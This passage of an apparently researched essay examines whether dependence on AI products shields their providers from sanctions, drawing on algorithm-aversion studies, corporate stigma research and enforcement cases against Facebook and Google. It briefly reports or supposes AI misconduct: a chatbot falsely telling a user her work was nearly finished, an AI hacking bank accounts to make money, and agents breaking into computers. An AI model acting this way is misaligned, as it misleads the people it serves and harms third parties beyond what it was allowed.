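Participants lost very little money by rejecting the model. In the first study, those who relied on it would have earned $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for those who relied on themselves, and participants could switch instantly. The study therefore shows how people treat a useful tool that they can easily do without. It didn't test whether they would have abandoned the model if their own predictions had been worthless.

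The model had made mistakes at the one task participants wanted it for, but it had not done anything morally wrong. Algorithm aversion is therefore consistent with moral decoupling, because people may drop a tool that gives them bad answers and still keep one whose maker has harmed somebody else.

Later studies have narrowed the original finding. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) showed in three studies that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can adjust its forecasts, even slightly. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reported that people prefer algorithmic to human judgement. This needn't conflict with the 2015 findings, because there too, participants who had seen no results were more confident in the model than in themselves. Participants who had watched the model err were less confident in it.

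People seem to react quite mildly to errors by generative AI. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), Anthis, Cha and colleagues showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram, of which one, three or five failed. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, with a reward of 50 cents if it succeeded. The average bid was 27 cents after one failure, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. Whether the tool had failed at easy or hard diagrams made no significant difference.

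If participants had expected the tool to succeed for them as often as it had in the demonstration, and had cared only about their average winnings, they would have bid 45 cents after one failure and 25 cents after five. Their bids actually fell by 6 cents, much less than the 20 cents this would predict. Participants may have doubted their own ability to instruct the tool, which would help explain why even the highest bids were low. Everyone saw at least one failure, so the experiment can't show how much the first one matters.

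Regular users can be even more forgiving. For *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026) interviewed and observed 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore. Even serious errors did not significantly change how much people used AI if they felt that it made them more capable. One business owner relied on a chatbot to prepare a presentation for investors. The chatbot repeatedly told her that the presentation was nearly finished, then failed ten hours before the meeting, and she had to do the work herself. She was angry but never considered giving up the chatbot, because she thought it had improved her life in other ways. An American medical student shrugged off a false figure in a chatbot's investment advice on the grounds that he had never trusted the chatbot.

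This looks like the forgiveness that dependence would produce, but the study wasn't an experiment. The researchers recruited people who were using AI daily, which left out anyone who had already quit in disgust. Several of the researchers work for Google, which sells a chatbot. The errors also hurt the users themselves, who could weigh the damage against their own gains, and that is a different decision from whether to punish a company for harming strangers.

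### Who gets the blame when an AI system does harm

People who are angry about an AI failure may not direct their anger at the company that made the system. In the first experiment in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), 50 participants read about a user who told an AI system to make money, which it did by hacking into bank accounts. They blamed the AI system more than the user. They also rated it as better able to foresee the outcome, at 67.9 on average against 38.1 for the user. Participants judged only those two, so the experiment didn't measure how much they would have blamed the developer. If people see the system as the culprit, its maker might escape some of the blame whether or not anybody depends on it. They might instead hold the maker responsible for everything the system does.

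*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026) comes closer to a legal sanction. Its mock jurors consider harm involving generative AI and assess three parties: the user, the victim, and the AI system together with the company that deployed it. Courts have to divide fault in this way. However, a juror has no particular reason to need the product, and the company that deployed the model may not have developed it. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) deals with continued use. Participants who have experienced a particular failure by an AI agent report how likely they were to delegate similar tasks afterwards, while the others imagine the failure and predict what they would do. People often predict their own behaviour badly, so the answers based on experience are probably more informative.

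None of these experiments on AI failures appears to vary how much participants rely on the product before they judge its maker, and possibly no published experiment does. The available evidence supports the narrower conclusions that people can condemn a company and still buy from it, and that regular users of AI often put up with its errors. We don't yet know whether these users would be less lenient if they had a good substitute.

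Even a clear effect in individuals might not carry over to agencies and firms. Participants in these studies spend a few minutes on a short scenario and answer alone, usually with at most a small bonus at stake. A regulator's staff apply a statute, consult lawyers and may have to defend their reasons in court. Such procedures could correct an individual's bias, but they could also fail to if everyone involved uses the same model and dreads losing it. In a company, a manager who is furious with a provider still has to persuade colleagues to pay for switching. Real decisions, such as those of the clients who left the accounting firm Arthur Andersen after the Enron scandal, are better evidence of how organisations behave, although those clients' alternatives were not randomly assigned.

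An experiment on dependence would be fairly easy to run. Participants could do paid work with an AI tool, with half of them also given an equally good rival tool. Everyone would then read that the first tool's maker had let an agent break into a hospital's computers. They would rate how serious this was, recommend a fine, and vote on whether to withdraw the tool for the rest of the session. Participants without the rival tool would lose earnings if it were withdrawn. If dependence mainly protects providers from bans, as the theory predicts, the two groups should recommend similar fines, but those without a rival tool should vote for withdrawal less often. Researchers could use the seriousness ratings to tell whether these participants had excused the break-in or had condemned it and kept the tool anyway.

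## Studies of stigma and lost reputation among companies

Until 2002, Arthur Andersen was one of the five largest accounting firms in the world. One of its clients was Enron, an energy company whose collapse was the first in a series of American fraud scandals. Investigators found that Andersen had destroyed documents related to Enron, and when plea negotiations failed, the Justice Department charged the firm with obstruction of justice. By the time Brickey (2003) described the case in *Andersen's Fall from Grace*, hardly anything was left of the firm.

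Most of the clients that left Andersen, Enron's auditor, had no connection to Enron. Andersen's service was useful to listed companies, which must have an auditor, but four other large firms also offered it. Jensen (2006), in *Should we stay or should we go?*, attributes the departures partly to "status anxiety", a client's fear that others will think less of it because they doubt the quality of its auditor. Clients feel this fear because they are accountable to outsiders such as shareholders, so a client could leave to protect its own reputation, whatever it thought of Andersen's conduct.

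This kind of embarrassment gives customers a reason to leave a provider they depend on. In the earlier example, dropping its AI provider would cost an insurer $150,000 in the first year. If staying with a disgraced provider would cost it $200,000 of its own customers' business that year, the insurer does better to leave. But if no rival model existed, leaving would cost $1 million, and the insurer would stay despite the embarrassment.

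Embarrassment also makes it riskier to wait for others to leave first. In the example of 1,000 businesses that share a provider, leaving cost each of them $100,000. Suppose that each business that stays loses $200 in trade for every business that has left, because staying looks worse as more businesses leave. No business gains by leaving first, if we ignore any improvement in the provider's practices. Once 500 have left, staying costs as much as leaving, and each further departure makes staying more expensive. Customers might therefore stay for weeks after a scandal and then leave in a rush.

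Andersen's clients also had practical reasons to leave. An auditor facing criminal charges might not be in business to sign next year's accounts. Switching also became easier because the remaining large firms bought 39 of the 65 Andersen offices that served public companies. Some clients left before their office was sold, but others could follow the staff who already knew their accounts. Blouin, Grein and Rountree, who studied how former clients chose a new auditor, list a higher risk of a failed audit among the drawbacks of switching. Clients with no other auditor available might have behaved very differently.

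### How a label spreads

In *A General Theory of Organizational Stigma*, Devers, Dewett and colleagues define a stigma as a label that makes a particular group, such as a company's suppliers, see a deep and discrediting flaw in the company. A reputation distinguishes a company from others, but people stop judging a stigmatized company on its own record and treat it as a typical member of a bad category.

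According to Devers and colleagues, stigmatization begins when someone sees a company violate a basic norm. If the act seems grave and the company could have prevented it, the observer may decide that the company's values oppose their own and that it will act similarly again. The observer then starts to portray the company as a villain, playing down its good qualities and reinterpreting its past. This label becomes a stigma only when enough of the observer's group accept it for it to sustain itself, which is more likely if the group's members think alike or the accuser has high standing among them. Devers and colleagues support these steps with earlier research and examples, but they don't test the theory as a whole.

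One of their examples shows that an organization can be blamed for a problem it didn't cause. Customers of the Port Authority of New York and New Jersey did not hold it responsible for the homelessness they saw in its facilities, but they expected it to solve the problem, and after a decade they began to doubt its values. An AI provider might escape blame the first time a customer uses its agent for a break-in, but be blamed if break-ins continue.

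Different groups can hold opposite views of the same company. Labour activists called Wal-Mart evil while many customers and financial analysts admired it. Researchers could likewise shun an AI provider while insurers and hospitals keep buying from it. Researchers read the same papers and meet at the same conferences, so a negative label should spread more easily among them than among customers in dozens of industries.

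People can also punish a stigmatised company without ending their dealings with it. When some computer makers went bankrupt in the 1980s, suppliers bargained for better terms, and some shipped them defective parts. A customer that depends on an AI provider could demand a discount, a shorter contract or a promise to pay for damage. These sanctions are less visible than a cancelled contract, so a researcher who counts only cancellations will overestimate how lenient customers are.

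Devers and colleagues discuss dependence only briefly, as a subject for future research. They suggest that people who need something a stigmatised company controls may be unable to respond fully until the balance of power shifts. Few of Wal-Mart's trading partners, for instance, could have afforded to drop it. If they are right, dependence could delay a sanction rather than prevent it. Customers would keep disapproving of the provider and leave when a good substitute arrived, perhaps long after journalists lost interest in the lapse.

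### Scandals and objectionable businesses

*Against all odds* (Hudson, 2008) distinguishes event stigma, which comes from a particular episode, from core stigma, which comes from what an organisation is or does. An organisation can recover from event stigma but not from core stigma. A tobacco company has a core stigma because people object to its ordinary product. Andersen had an event stigma, since few people object to auditing, but it lost its clients too quickly to recover.

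An AI provider could suffer both lost reputation and stigma. A break-in by one of its agents could damage its reputation, and the provider can respond by investigating, compensating the victim and changing its testing. But people who think that nobody should build more capable models would object to the provider even if it never had a lapse, so better testing won't satisfy them.

Organisations can survive a core stigma for a long time, partly by protecting the people who deal with them. Hudson and Okhuysen (2009), in *Not with a Ten-Foot Pole*, explain how men's bathhouses avoid attention and limit the stigma that passes to their customers, suppliers and regulators. Open association with a stigmatised company can be harmful even when the company offers money. In the 1990s, more than half of the charities that the tobacco company Philip Morris offered to fund refused the money, according to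 Devers and colleagues. Many businesses use AI models through other companies' software, so outsiders may not know whose model they use. Those businesses have less reason to worry about their reputations than Andersen's clients did, because listed companies publicly name their auditors.

Having other lines of business can also reduce disapproval. Vergne (2012), in *Stigmatized Categories and Public Disapproval of Organizations*, studied the global arms industry from 1996 to 2007 and found that making weapons did not automatically bring disapproval. Companies that were also active in other industries drew less disapproval, because their other work diluted attention to the weapons. By this reasoning, Google should attract less disapproval for an AI lapse than Anthropic, which sells little besides Claude. This could easily be mistaken for a shield effect, because people also depend on many of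 Google's other products.

Disapproval doesn't necessarily cost a company money. In *The disparate economic outcomes of stigma*, Sadri, Piazza and colleagues (2023) use evidence from the arms industry to argue that the economic damage depends on what a company is accused of and who accuses it. A peace group's criticism presumably does little harm to a missile maker whose customers are defence ministries. An AI provider with many business customers would probably lose more if insurers called its agents unsafe than if a campaign group did.

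*Asset divestment as a response to media attacks in stigmatized industries* found that arms companies became more likely to sell off weapons businesses after media attacks on themselves or their peers, though attacks on themselves had more effect. A company that makes only AI models can't sell that business and carry on. It could instead adopt defensive practices or try to manage how others see it, milder responses that *Categorical Stigma and Firm Disengagement*, a study of American nuclear power, contrasts with withdrawal. It could also retire a model or dismiss the managers responsible for it, much as Lehman Brothers and Capital One closed their subprime mortgage units when that business became disreputable.

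A lapse seems most likely to damage the whole industry if it results from a practice every provider shares. If an agent broke into computers because its developer had trained it to pursue goals persistently, people might reasonably worry about every agent trained that way. If the developer then hid the break-in for a month, people would have more reason to think that developer unusually dishonest. Critics can also try to spread blame by comparing one industry to another. *Discursive struggles and contested stigma extensions* describes how people have likened sugar, fossil fuels and genetically modified food to tobacco.

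An industry-wide stigma could even protect the provider that caused it. Customers of a disgraced supplier normally avoid embarrassment by switching to a respectable one. If they think all AI providers are equally bad, they can avoid it only by giving up AI models altogether. The insurer would then have to forgo the full $1 million to restore its reputation.

### Skill and character

People may lose faith in a company's honesty without doubting its products. In *The path dependence of organizational reputation*, Mishina, Block and Mannor (2012) distinguish a company's capability reputation, which is what people think it can do, from its character reputation, which is how they think it will behave. A fraudulent bank might keep its reputation for making money, while a bankrupt maker of solar panels might lose its capability reputation and still seem sincere about the environment.

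Reputations for capability and character also respond differently to good and bad news. Emily Block, one of the researchers, compares capability to a sprinter's record in *Bad Rap Against Your Reputation?* (Hardy 2012). Once a sprinter has set a record, everyone knows they can run that fast, and a slower race doesn't change that. Companies get little credit for good character because people expect it, but a single fraud can convince people that a company is dishonest. Block thinks BP's advertisements about its environmental work failed after the 2010 Gulf of Mexico oil spill because people judged them in light of the spill.

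An AI provider with a reputation for excellent models should therefore be able to survive a few embarrassing errors. Concealing a break-in would be harder to recover from, because releasing a better model wouldn't make the provider seem more honest. The provider might still keep customers, since people can judge a company's performance separately from its morals.

Park and Rogan (2019), in *Capability Reputation, Character Reputation, and Exchange Partners’ Reactions to Adverse Events*, tested the distinction on 57 operators of American gas pipelines between 2004 and 2013. They counted how many customers each operator gained and lost after accidents, which ranged from minor leaks to large, sometimes fatal ruptures. A reputation for capability helped operators win new customers after an accident, while a reputation for good character helped them keep existing ones. Park and Rogan argue that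 new customers can't yet judge the quality of the service, whereas existing customers know it and worry more about being treated unfairly. Both kinds of reputation protected operators much less when they could have prevented the accident.

If AI customers behave the same way, a provider known for the best models will keep attracting new customers after a break-in and will lose existing ones mainly if they feel deceived. Evidence that the provider had ignored a warning from its own testers would hurt its reputation with both new and existing customers.

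These effects are hard to separate from dependence, however. Pipeline contracts in the study lasted 9.5 years on average and were worth about $2 million each, so some customers may have stayed because their contracts bound them. A company considered the best at something is also likely to be hard to replace, and customers who seem to trust its skill may have no good alternative. The same doubt applies to well-known companies that have survived crises. Influence's *How companies survive crises through capability and character* (2025) reports that Rupert Younger, of the Oxford Centre for Corporate Reputation, credits the dual nature of reputation for the survival of Boeing, BP, Goldman Sachs and Volkswagen. But airlines have very few other makers of large jets to choose from, which may explain Boeing's survival at least as well.

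### Why admired companies can lose more

A good reputation can earn a company the benefit of the doubt, but it also raises expectations. Rhee and Haunschild (2006), in *The Liability of Good Reputation*, tested these opposing ideas on US car recalls. After severe recalls, highly regarded carmakers lost more market share than others, probably because a serious defect in a well-regarded car is more surprising and attracts more attention.

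This penalty was especially large when substitutes were available, according to Park and Rogan's summary of the study. We would expect this if dependence protects companies, and unlike the experiments on moral judgement, the evidence comes from people spending their own money. But falling sales aren't necessarily punishment. Someone who buys a different car after a recall may just want a safe one, which is easier to get if a similar car is on sale nearby. The result therefore supports the claim that customers leave more readily when they have alternatives, but it doesn't show that customers without alternatives judge the company less harshly.

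In *Reputation as a Benefit and a Burden?*, Zavyalova, Pfarrer and colleagues (2016) studied donations to 658 American universities from 1999 to 2009. They found that admirers and outsiders can react in opposite ways when a university commits a major violation of the rules of college sport. They counted the rules each university had broken, and treated the 50 universities ranked highest by *U.S. News & World Report* as having a high reputation.

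After a violation of one rule, donors who had never attended the university gave 4.1% less to a top-50 university, but only 1.1% less to a lower-ranked one. Former students gave 4.5% more to a top-50 university and 0.8% less to a lower-ranked one. The authors argue that graduates of a prestigious university see it as part of their identity, so they blame circumstances or play down the offence, while other donors lack that attachment and react more to the disappointment.

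In a separate analysis of 42 top-ranked universities, donations from former students rose with the number of broken rules, peaked between two and three, and then fell. The estimates imply that donations would be lower after five broken rules than after none. They also imply a rise of about 40% after one broken rule, far more than the 4.5% in the main analysis, so the exact figures are unreliable. The finding about outsiders is also somewhat fragile, since it lost statistical significance when the researchers extended the high-reputation group from 50 universities to 55.

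Attachment of this kind differs from dependence. Graduates can stop donating without losing their degrees, so fear of losing a service doesn't explain their generosity after a scandal. Some users of AI models are probably attached to a provider in the same way, because they admire its mission or enjoy talking to its chatbot. If they defend it after a break-in, they may look dependent even though they could switch to another provider in an afternoon. Unlike dependence, their loyalty might survive the arrival of an equally good rival.

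A provider that advertises its caution takes a risk under either account of reputation. The advertising may win it committed supporters who excuse a first lapse, but outsiders will expect more of it and may judge it more harshly than they would a company that promised nothing. Fame probably increases the risk. *Well Known or Well Liked?* found that being liked protects a company's market value at the start of a crisis, but less so if the company is very well known or if people hold it responsible.

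### How AI providers differ

Carmakers and accounting firms had close competitors when their scandals broke. AI providers also have competitors, and many businesses already pay for two models, so the Andersen case may be a fair guide to what those businesses could do. An organisation that has built its work around one provider's agents is more like a gas producer with only one pipeline nearby, and the Andersen case is a poor guide to its options.

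Most of these studies measure the reactions of customers, donors or investors rather than regulators and courts. The car and university results do not imply that a highly regarded AI provider would receive a larger fine. However, if a provider lost customers after a lapse, a ban might be easier to impose because fewer people would complain.

The older industries also had more settled standards. Everyone understood that an auditor should not destroy evidence, but people still disagree about how much testing an AI agent needs before release, or how soon a provider should disclose a break-in. A stigma can't spread through a group whose members don't agree that anyone broke a rule. Standards can also weaken. Devers and colleagues note that the stigma of corporate bankruptcy in the United States had almost vanished by the time they wrote. If break-ins by AI agents became common, customers might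 treat them as a normal part of using the technology, and even a provider that was easy to replace would then lose little business over one.

A company can also replace the customers it loses with worse ones. Park and Rogan cite a 2007 study by Bilian Sullivan, Pamela Haunschild and Karen Page, which found that after revelations of environmental violations, tax evasion and similar acts, companies were more likely to lose partners, and their new partners were of lower quality. An AI provider might lose its most careful customers after a lapse and replace them with businesses that ask fewer questions. Its revenue would look healthy, but it would have lost the customers most likely to notice the next lapse.

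## Enforcement records of large companies and big technology firms

Cases against large companies are another place to look for a shield effect. Judges have to explain their decisions, which customers who abandon a disgraced company rarely have to do, and prosecutors and regulators at least leave records that researchers can count. Most of these companies broke accounting, privacy or competition rules, which is different from failing to control an AI system. But officials faced a similar choice between a penalty that left the business running and one that might disrupt everyone who relied on it.

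### Agreements in place of convictions

American prosecutors often settle with a company instead of seeking a conviction. Under a deferred prosecution agreement, they file criminal charges, suspend them while the company carries out reforms, and drop them if it complies. Under a non-prosecution agreement, they never file charges. Either way the company avoids a conviction, which could lead to debarment, a formal bar on government contracts.

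The law professor Brandon Garrett built a register of these cases because no official one existed. It includes more than 2,000 federal corporate convictions, according to The New Rambler's *How Should Prosecutors Punish Corporate Criminals?*, and 255 agreements from 2001 to 2012, according to Criminal Law and Criminal Justice Books' *Too Big To Jail*. The largest public companies received a disproportionate share of the agreements, according to UVA Today's *Law Professor's Book Takes Government to Task for Going Easy on Corporations*. Garrett found in *Too Big to Jail* that many companies paid no criminal fine and that their promised reforms were usually vague.

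In *Too Vast to Succeed*, a review of Garrett's book, Baer writes that prosecutors compromise partly because they fear the collateral damage from an indictment. Some of that fear could come from people's dependence on a company's products. If a drug maker loses the right to sell to public health programmes, patients may lose a medicine that nobody else makes. But employees and shareholders suffer when a company collapses even if its customers can easily go elsewhere, as most of Arthur Andersen's could. Prosecutors may therefore spare a company even if nobody particularly needs its product.

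Another explanation is that some companies will spend hundreds of millions of dollars on lawyers, as Garrett notes, so an agreement may be the only result prosecutors can get. The type of crime matters too. Garrett told Corporate Crime Reporter in *Too Big to Jail* that the Justice Department mostly obtained guilty pleas for environmental crimes and agreements for foreign bribery, although nothing inherent in the crimes required this. If large companies are more often accused of bribery, they will get more agreements whatever prosecutors think of their products.

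Foreign companies often paid the largest fines and were the least likely to get agreements, according to a *Book Review* of Garrett's work. Dependence could explain this if American officials worry less about jobs and services abroad. However, foreign companies may also have committed different crimes or cooperated less with investigators.

A more basic difficulty is that there is no public count of the cases prosecutors dropped. Suppose prosecutors have evidence against 100 large companies and 100 small ones. They convict 10 of the large companies, make agreements with 40 and drop the other 50 cases. They convict 20 of the small companies and drop the other 80 cases. In the published record, four in five large companies avoid conviction and no small company does, even though prosecutors acted against half of the large companies and only a fifth of the small ones. An agreement is lenient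 if the company would otherwise have been convicted, but harsh if prosecutors would otherwise have dropped the case, and Garrett's data can't show which would have happened.

### Large employers and the securities regulator

*The Political Influence of Voters' Interests on SEC Enforcement* (Heese, 2019) found that large employers were less likely to face enforcement actions from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets. The proposed explanation is that voters care about employment, politicians care about voters, and the SEC answers to politicians.

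Large employers might face less enforcement because they keep better accounts, so evidence from changes in political pressure is more persuasive. Heese found that large employers based in politically important states were less likely to face enforcement during presidential elections. In an earlier version of the research, large employers also faced less enforcement if their headquarters were in the districts of senior members of Congress who sat on committees overseeing the SEC. Better accounting doesn't explain either pattern. However, the SEC might delay some cases until after an election to avoid appearing to interfere, which would change the timing of a sanction more than its severity.

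Lobbying and donations could produce a similar pattern. Studies generally find that companies gain regulatory advantages from political involvement, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are CEO Political Donations Linked to the Risk of SEC Enforcement Actions?*. Heese's earlier results held after controlling for political contributions, location and accounting quality. That version also measured "labour intensity", which could include smaller businesses that employ many people for their size, according to The D&O Diary's *Politics and SEC Enforcement* (2015). This helps separate the effect of providing jobs from the effect of a company's wealth.

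Heese's findings support Lindblom's argument about officials who need companies to invest and hire. They provide little evidence about dependence on a company's products, since a government can need a carmaker's jobs even if no driver needs its cars. AI developers employ few people relative to their value, so this kind of protection should be weaker for them.

### Facebook's $5 billion settlement

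In July 2019 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, announced a $5 billion settlement with Facebook. The FTC accused the company of deceiving users about their control over their data, in breach of an order that Facebook had accepted in 2012. The penalty was far larger than any government had previously imposed for privacy violations, and equal to about 9% of Facebook's 2018 revenue. Facebook also agreed to set up a privacy committee on its board, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had to certify compliance every quarter.

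The commissioners approved the Facebook settlement by three votes to two. Rohit Chopra objected that it didn't change Facebook's business of collecting data to sell advertising, and Rebecca Slaughter wanted to take both Facebook and Zuckerberg to court. The majority replied that the commission was unlikely to win as much from a judge. Users' dependence on Facebook is a poor explanation for the majority's choice, because people would have kept their accounts even if the commission had sued Zuckerberg or limited data collection. The risk of losing in court explains the choice at least as well.

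Facebook's shares rose 1.8% on the day in July when *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the commission had approved the deal, adding roughly $10 billion to the company's market value, or twice the fine. Investors had known since April that Facebook expected to pay $3 billion to $5 billion, so the share price already reflected most of the cost. The rise therefore suggests that investors were relieved Facebook had avoided a harsher sanction, such as restrictions on advertising, but it doesn't show that the fine cost the company nothing.

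Facebook's revenue grew by 27% in 2019, the year of the record fine. In 2023 the FTC accused the company, by then renamed Meta, of breaking the 2019 terms as well, and proposed to bar it from profiting from the data of users under 18. If the accusation is correct, neither the 2012 order nor the fine made the company comply.

### The search case against Google

Judge Amit Mehta ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in internet search. Google had paid phone makers, mobile networks and browser developers to make it their exclusive default search engine, and it paid such partners more than $26 billion in 2021. American law provides no civil fine for this offence, so Mehta could only order Google to change its conduct or sell assets. The government wanted Google to sell its Chrome browser, stop nearly all payments for search placement, and sell the Android operating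 system later if competition did not recover.

Mehta refused all of these in the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025). He banned exclusive contracts, limited default deals to a year at a time, and ordered Google to share some search data with competitors and supply them with search results. The judgment was to last six years, though the government had asked for up to ten.

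Mehta objected to selling Chrome mainly because he wanted clearer evidence that Google's contracts had contributed significantly to its monopoly. He thought Google's dominance owed a lot to lawful advantages, including the best search results. To prove that Google had broken the law, the government had to show only that the contracts seemed capable of contributing significantly to the monopoly, but Mehta held that a more drastic remedy, such as a forced sale, required stronger evidence of cause. Google argued that the government had to prove Google would have lost its dominance without the contracts, and Mehta rejected that test as practically impossible to meet.

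A good product can therefore protect a company even if nobody depends on it. The product's quality could explain the company's market position without any wrongdoing, which makes a forced sale harder to justify. This isn't a shield effect, and it should help an AI provider little after a safety lapse, because a regulator doesn't have to prove how the provider became large to ban a dangerous agent.

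Mehta also expected a sale to damage Chrome, which relies on Google's computing infrastructure and engineers for security, storage and other functions. More than 80% of Chrome's users live outside the United States, the only market the case covered. The government's economist predicted that the sale would move just 7% of the market to competitors.

The refusal to ban payments is better evidence of a shield effect, because Mehta accepted that the reasons for a ban were sound. The payments gave Google's partners a strong incentive to keep Google as the default search engine. Yet Mehta expected many of them to keep it without payment, because their customers preferred it. Google would then save tens of billions of dollars while its partners lost the income. Partners that chose another search engine would probably earn less too, since competitors would no longer have to outbid Google. Mozilla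 feared that the loss could put its Firefox browser out of business, and phone companies warned of higher prices and fewer new features.

Mehta could not say whether any of this would happen, but he considered the risk reason enough to refuse. The government's economist thought consumers would gain in the long run but couldn't say how long that would take. Mehta also cited the study by Allcott and colleagues, who had modelled making Bing the default in desktop browsers. In their model, Google's market share would fall significantly, but people would benefit much less from search, because inattentive users who preferred Google would stay with Bing.

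A judge declined to impose a ban that might have restored competition, partly because other businesses and their customers relied on Google. Many of those businesses relied on Google's money as much as on its search engine. The ban would have left the search engine available to everyone, so dependence can weaken even a sanction that doesn't cut off access to a service.

Mehta thought it was more acceptable to let Google keep paying because new competitors could challenge it without a ban. Investors were putting hundreds of billions of dollars into generative AI, and chatbots had begun to take over some uses of search. In theory, better alternatives should make a judge more willing to punish, but they made Mehta less willing. His reasoning suits competition law, which is meant to create rivals. It would be odd after a safety lapse, because a rival's safe model does little to stop the first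 provider's agents from breaking into computers.

Critics thought the judge had done little to address the offence. Tech Policy Press' *Without a Payment Ban, What Can We Expect* objects that Google can keep paying for default placement, the practice at the centre of the case. Melamed (2025), however, defends the decision not to break up the company in *Appraising the Google Search Antitrust Remedies* and thinks most of the remedy fits the offence well.

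Both sides have appealed. MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026) reports that the federal government wants the appeals court to reverse the decision on payments, and Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default* reports that the states do too. Google wants the court to overturn the whole verdict because, it argues, it competed on merit, according to MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026). Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports that the two sides asked for a hearing as early as 9 December 2026. They still disagree about how to carry out the existing order. Mehta has said he would reconsider a payment ban if competition does not recover.

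### A second refusal to break up Google

A case about online advertising gave the government a stronger argument for a sale. Google runs an exchange where advertisers bid for space on websites, and it supplies the ad server, the software publishers use to manage that space. Judge Leonie Brinkema ruled in 2025 that Google had illegally tied the two together. Google had acquired its ad server by buying DoubleClick in 2008, whereas Mehta had stressed that Google built Chrome itself and had not used it to break the law.

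According to Kirkwood (2026), *Can the EU Still Break Up Google?*, Brinkema nevertheless ruled in September 2026 that a break-up was "neither realistic nor needed". She ordered Google to make its products work with those of competitors and to let publishers take their data to other ad servers. Google also had to drop pricing and bidding rules that had favoured its exchange.

Her doubts were largely practical. Digiday reports that during the trial she questioned whether a credible buyer existed, since a purchase by an obvious candidate such as Microsoft would need its own competition review. The market was also changing quickly, and a court would probably suspend any sale during years of appeals. A sale that took effect only after the market had changed would be less effective, whether or not anyone needed the product.

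Publishers depended heavily on Google's server because it was the only way to get full access to Google's advertisers. Google's rules also led it to overcharge publishers, according to Montoya (2026) in *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech*. Publishers complained despite their dependence, and the European Commission's *Commission Decision* (2025) in a parallel case lists a publishers' association among the complainants.

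### Fines in the European Union

The European Commission, the EU's executive, can fine companies directly for breaking competition law. It also enforces two newer laws. The Digital Markets Act imposes special duties on very large platforms, called gatekeepers, and the Digital Services Act requires large online services to assess and reduce risks. The figures below come from Xinhua's *EU fines Google 890 mln euros over search bias, Play Store restrictions* (2026), Euractiv's *Un an après, l'UE bute à nouveau sur le démantèlement* (2026) and the law firm Sorainen.

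| Company and year | Law | Conduct | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple, 2025 | Digital Markets Act | Restricting app developers from directing customers to cheaper offers | €500 million |
| Meta, 2025 | Digital Markets Act | Making users choose between paying and accepting personalised advertising | €200 million |
| Google, 2025 | Competition law | Favouring its own advertising services | €2.95 billion |
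| AliExpress, 2026 | Digital Services Act | Failing to assess and reduce risks properly | €550 million |
| Google, 2026 | Digital Markets Act | Favouring its own services in search and restricting app developers | €890 million |

In July 2026 the EU's highest court also upheld a fine of about €4.1 billion against Google over Android (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Google Android*, 2026). The Commission had imposed the original penalty in 2018, so Google spent eight years contesting it, which may have weakened any deterrent effect.

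These sums look smaller when compared with the company's income. The search part of the 2026 fine, €460 million, was 0.13% of the annual turnover of Alphabet, Google's parent company, according to PPC Land's *Google faces cease and desist orders on nine services*. The full €890 million was about 0.25% of turnover, or less than one day's revenue, while the law allows fines of up to 10%. Facebook's American settlement took about 9% of its annual revenue, so penalties vary widely even among companies whose services people use every day.

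Google defended itself by pointing to its usefulness. *Google is facing a $1 billion fine over Play Store and Search* (Rao, 2026) reports Google's argument that its detailed search results let people reach travel providers without paying intermediaries, and that removing them had reduced bookings and tourism revenue. The Commission fined Google anyway and gave it 60 days to comply, after which it could face periodic penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay.

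The Commission may have had other reasons for setting the fine far below the maximum. Google had already begun testing changes, and the European Commission's *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (2026) describes some of them as substantial progress. Euronews' *Brussels slaps €890m fine on Google despite looming new US tariffs* (2026) reports that the United States was also threatening new tariffs. Fear of another government's retaliation could lead to a small fine, as could fear of losing a search engine, but they are different reasons.

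The case against AliExpress, a Chinese marketplace, is the closest of these to a safety lapse. AliExpress received a larger fine than Google did for its conduct in search, and European shoppers can probably replace AliExpress more easily than Google. This is consistent with usefulness shielding a company from sanction, but the two companies broke different laws, and a single comparison between an American company and a Chinese one is weak evidence.

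The Commission has been more willing than American judges to discuss break-ups. In the advertising case, it took the view that only selling part of Google's services would end the conflict of interest (Constantin, 2026, *A US court says Google keeps its ad exchange*). But it first asked Google to propose a solution, and a year after the €2.95 billion fine it had still not ordered a sale. Under the Digital Markets Act, the Commission can generally force a sale only after finding systematic non-compliance, which usually means at least three decisions against a gatekeeper within eight years. Google received its first two in July 2026.

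### Why fines are more common than break-ups

Competition authorities have found it easier to fine technology companies than to split them up. The US Justice Department and the FTC have lost all three of their recent attempts to break up large ones, according to Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*. The Meta case is not evidence for or against leniency, because a judge found in November 2025 that Meta did not have a monopoly, so there was no offence to remedy. Courts considered ordering a sale only in the two Google cases.

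Unlike a ban, a break-up needn't take a product away from anyone. In 1984 AT&T gave up its local telephone companies under a settlement with the Justice Department. Most Americans relied on those companies, and their phones kept working under the new owners. Customers' dependence on a company should therefore protect it from a break-up only if dividing it would make the product worse or interrupt the service.

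Mehta feared that for Chrome, so the difficulty of designing a break-up is partly related to users' dependence on the product. If users could move to an equally good browser in five minutes, damage to Chrome would matter much less. Companies can also make a break-up harder by building their products on shared infrastructure. An AI provider that runs its models, agents and cloud services as one system would be harder to divide than one that keeps them separate, even if customers found both equally useful.

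Opponents of the Google rulings don't accept that disruption should decide the remedy. *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper* (Vaheesan, 2026) cites a Supreme Court precedent that courts cannot deny the government an effective structural remedy because of hardship. Mehta cited the same precedent, but read it as applying once a court has found that milder measures will not work. He thought the government hadn't shown this for Chrome. The disagreement is partly about evidence, and will be easier to settle if Google's competitors use the shared data and still fail to gain customers.

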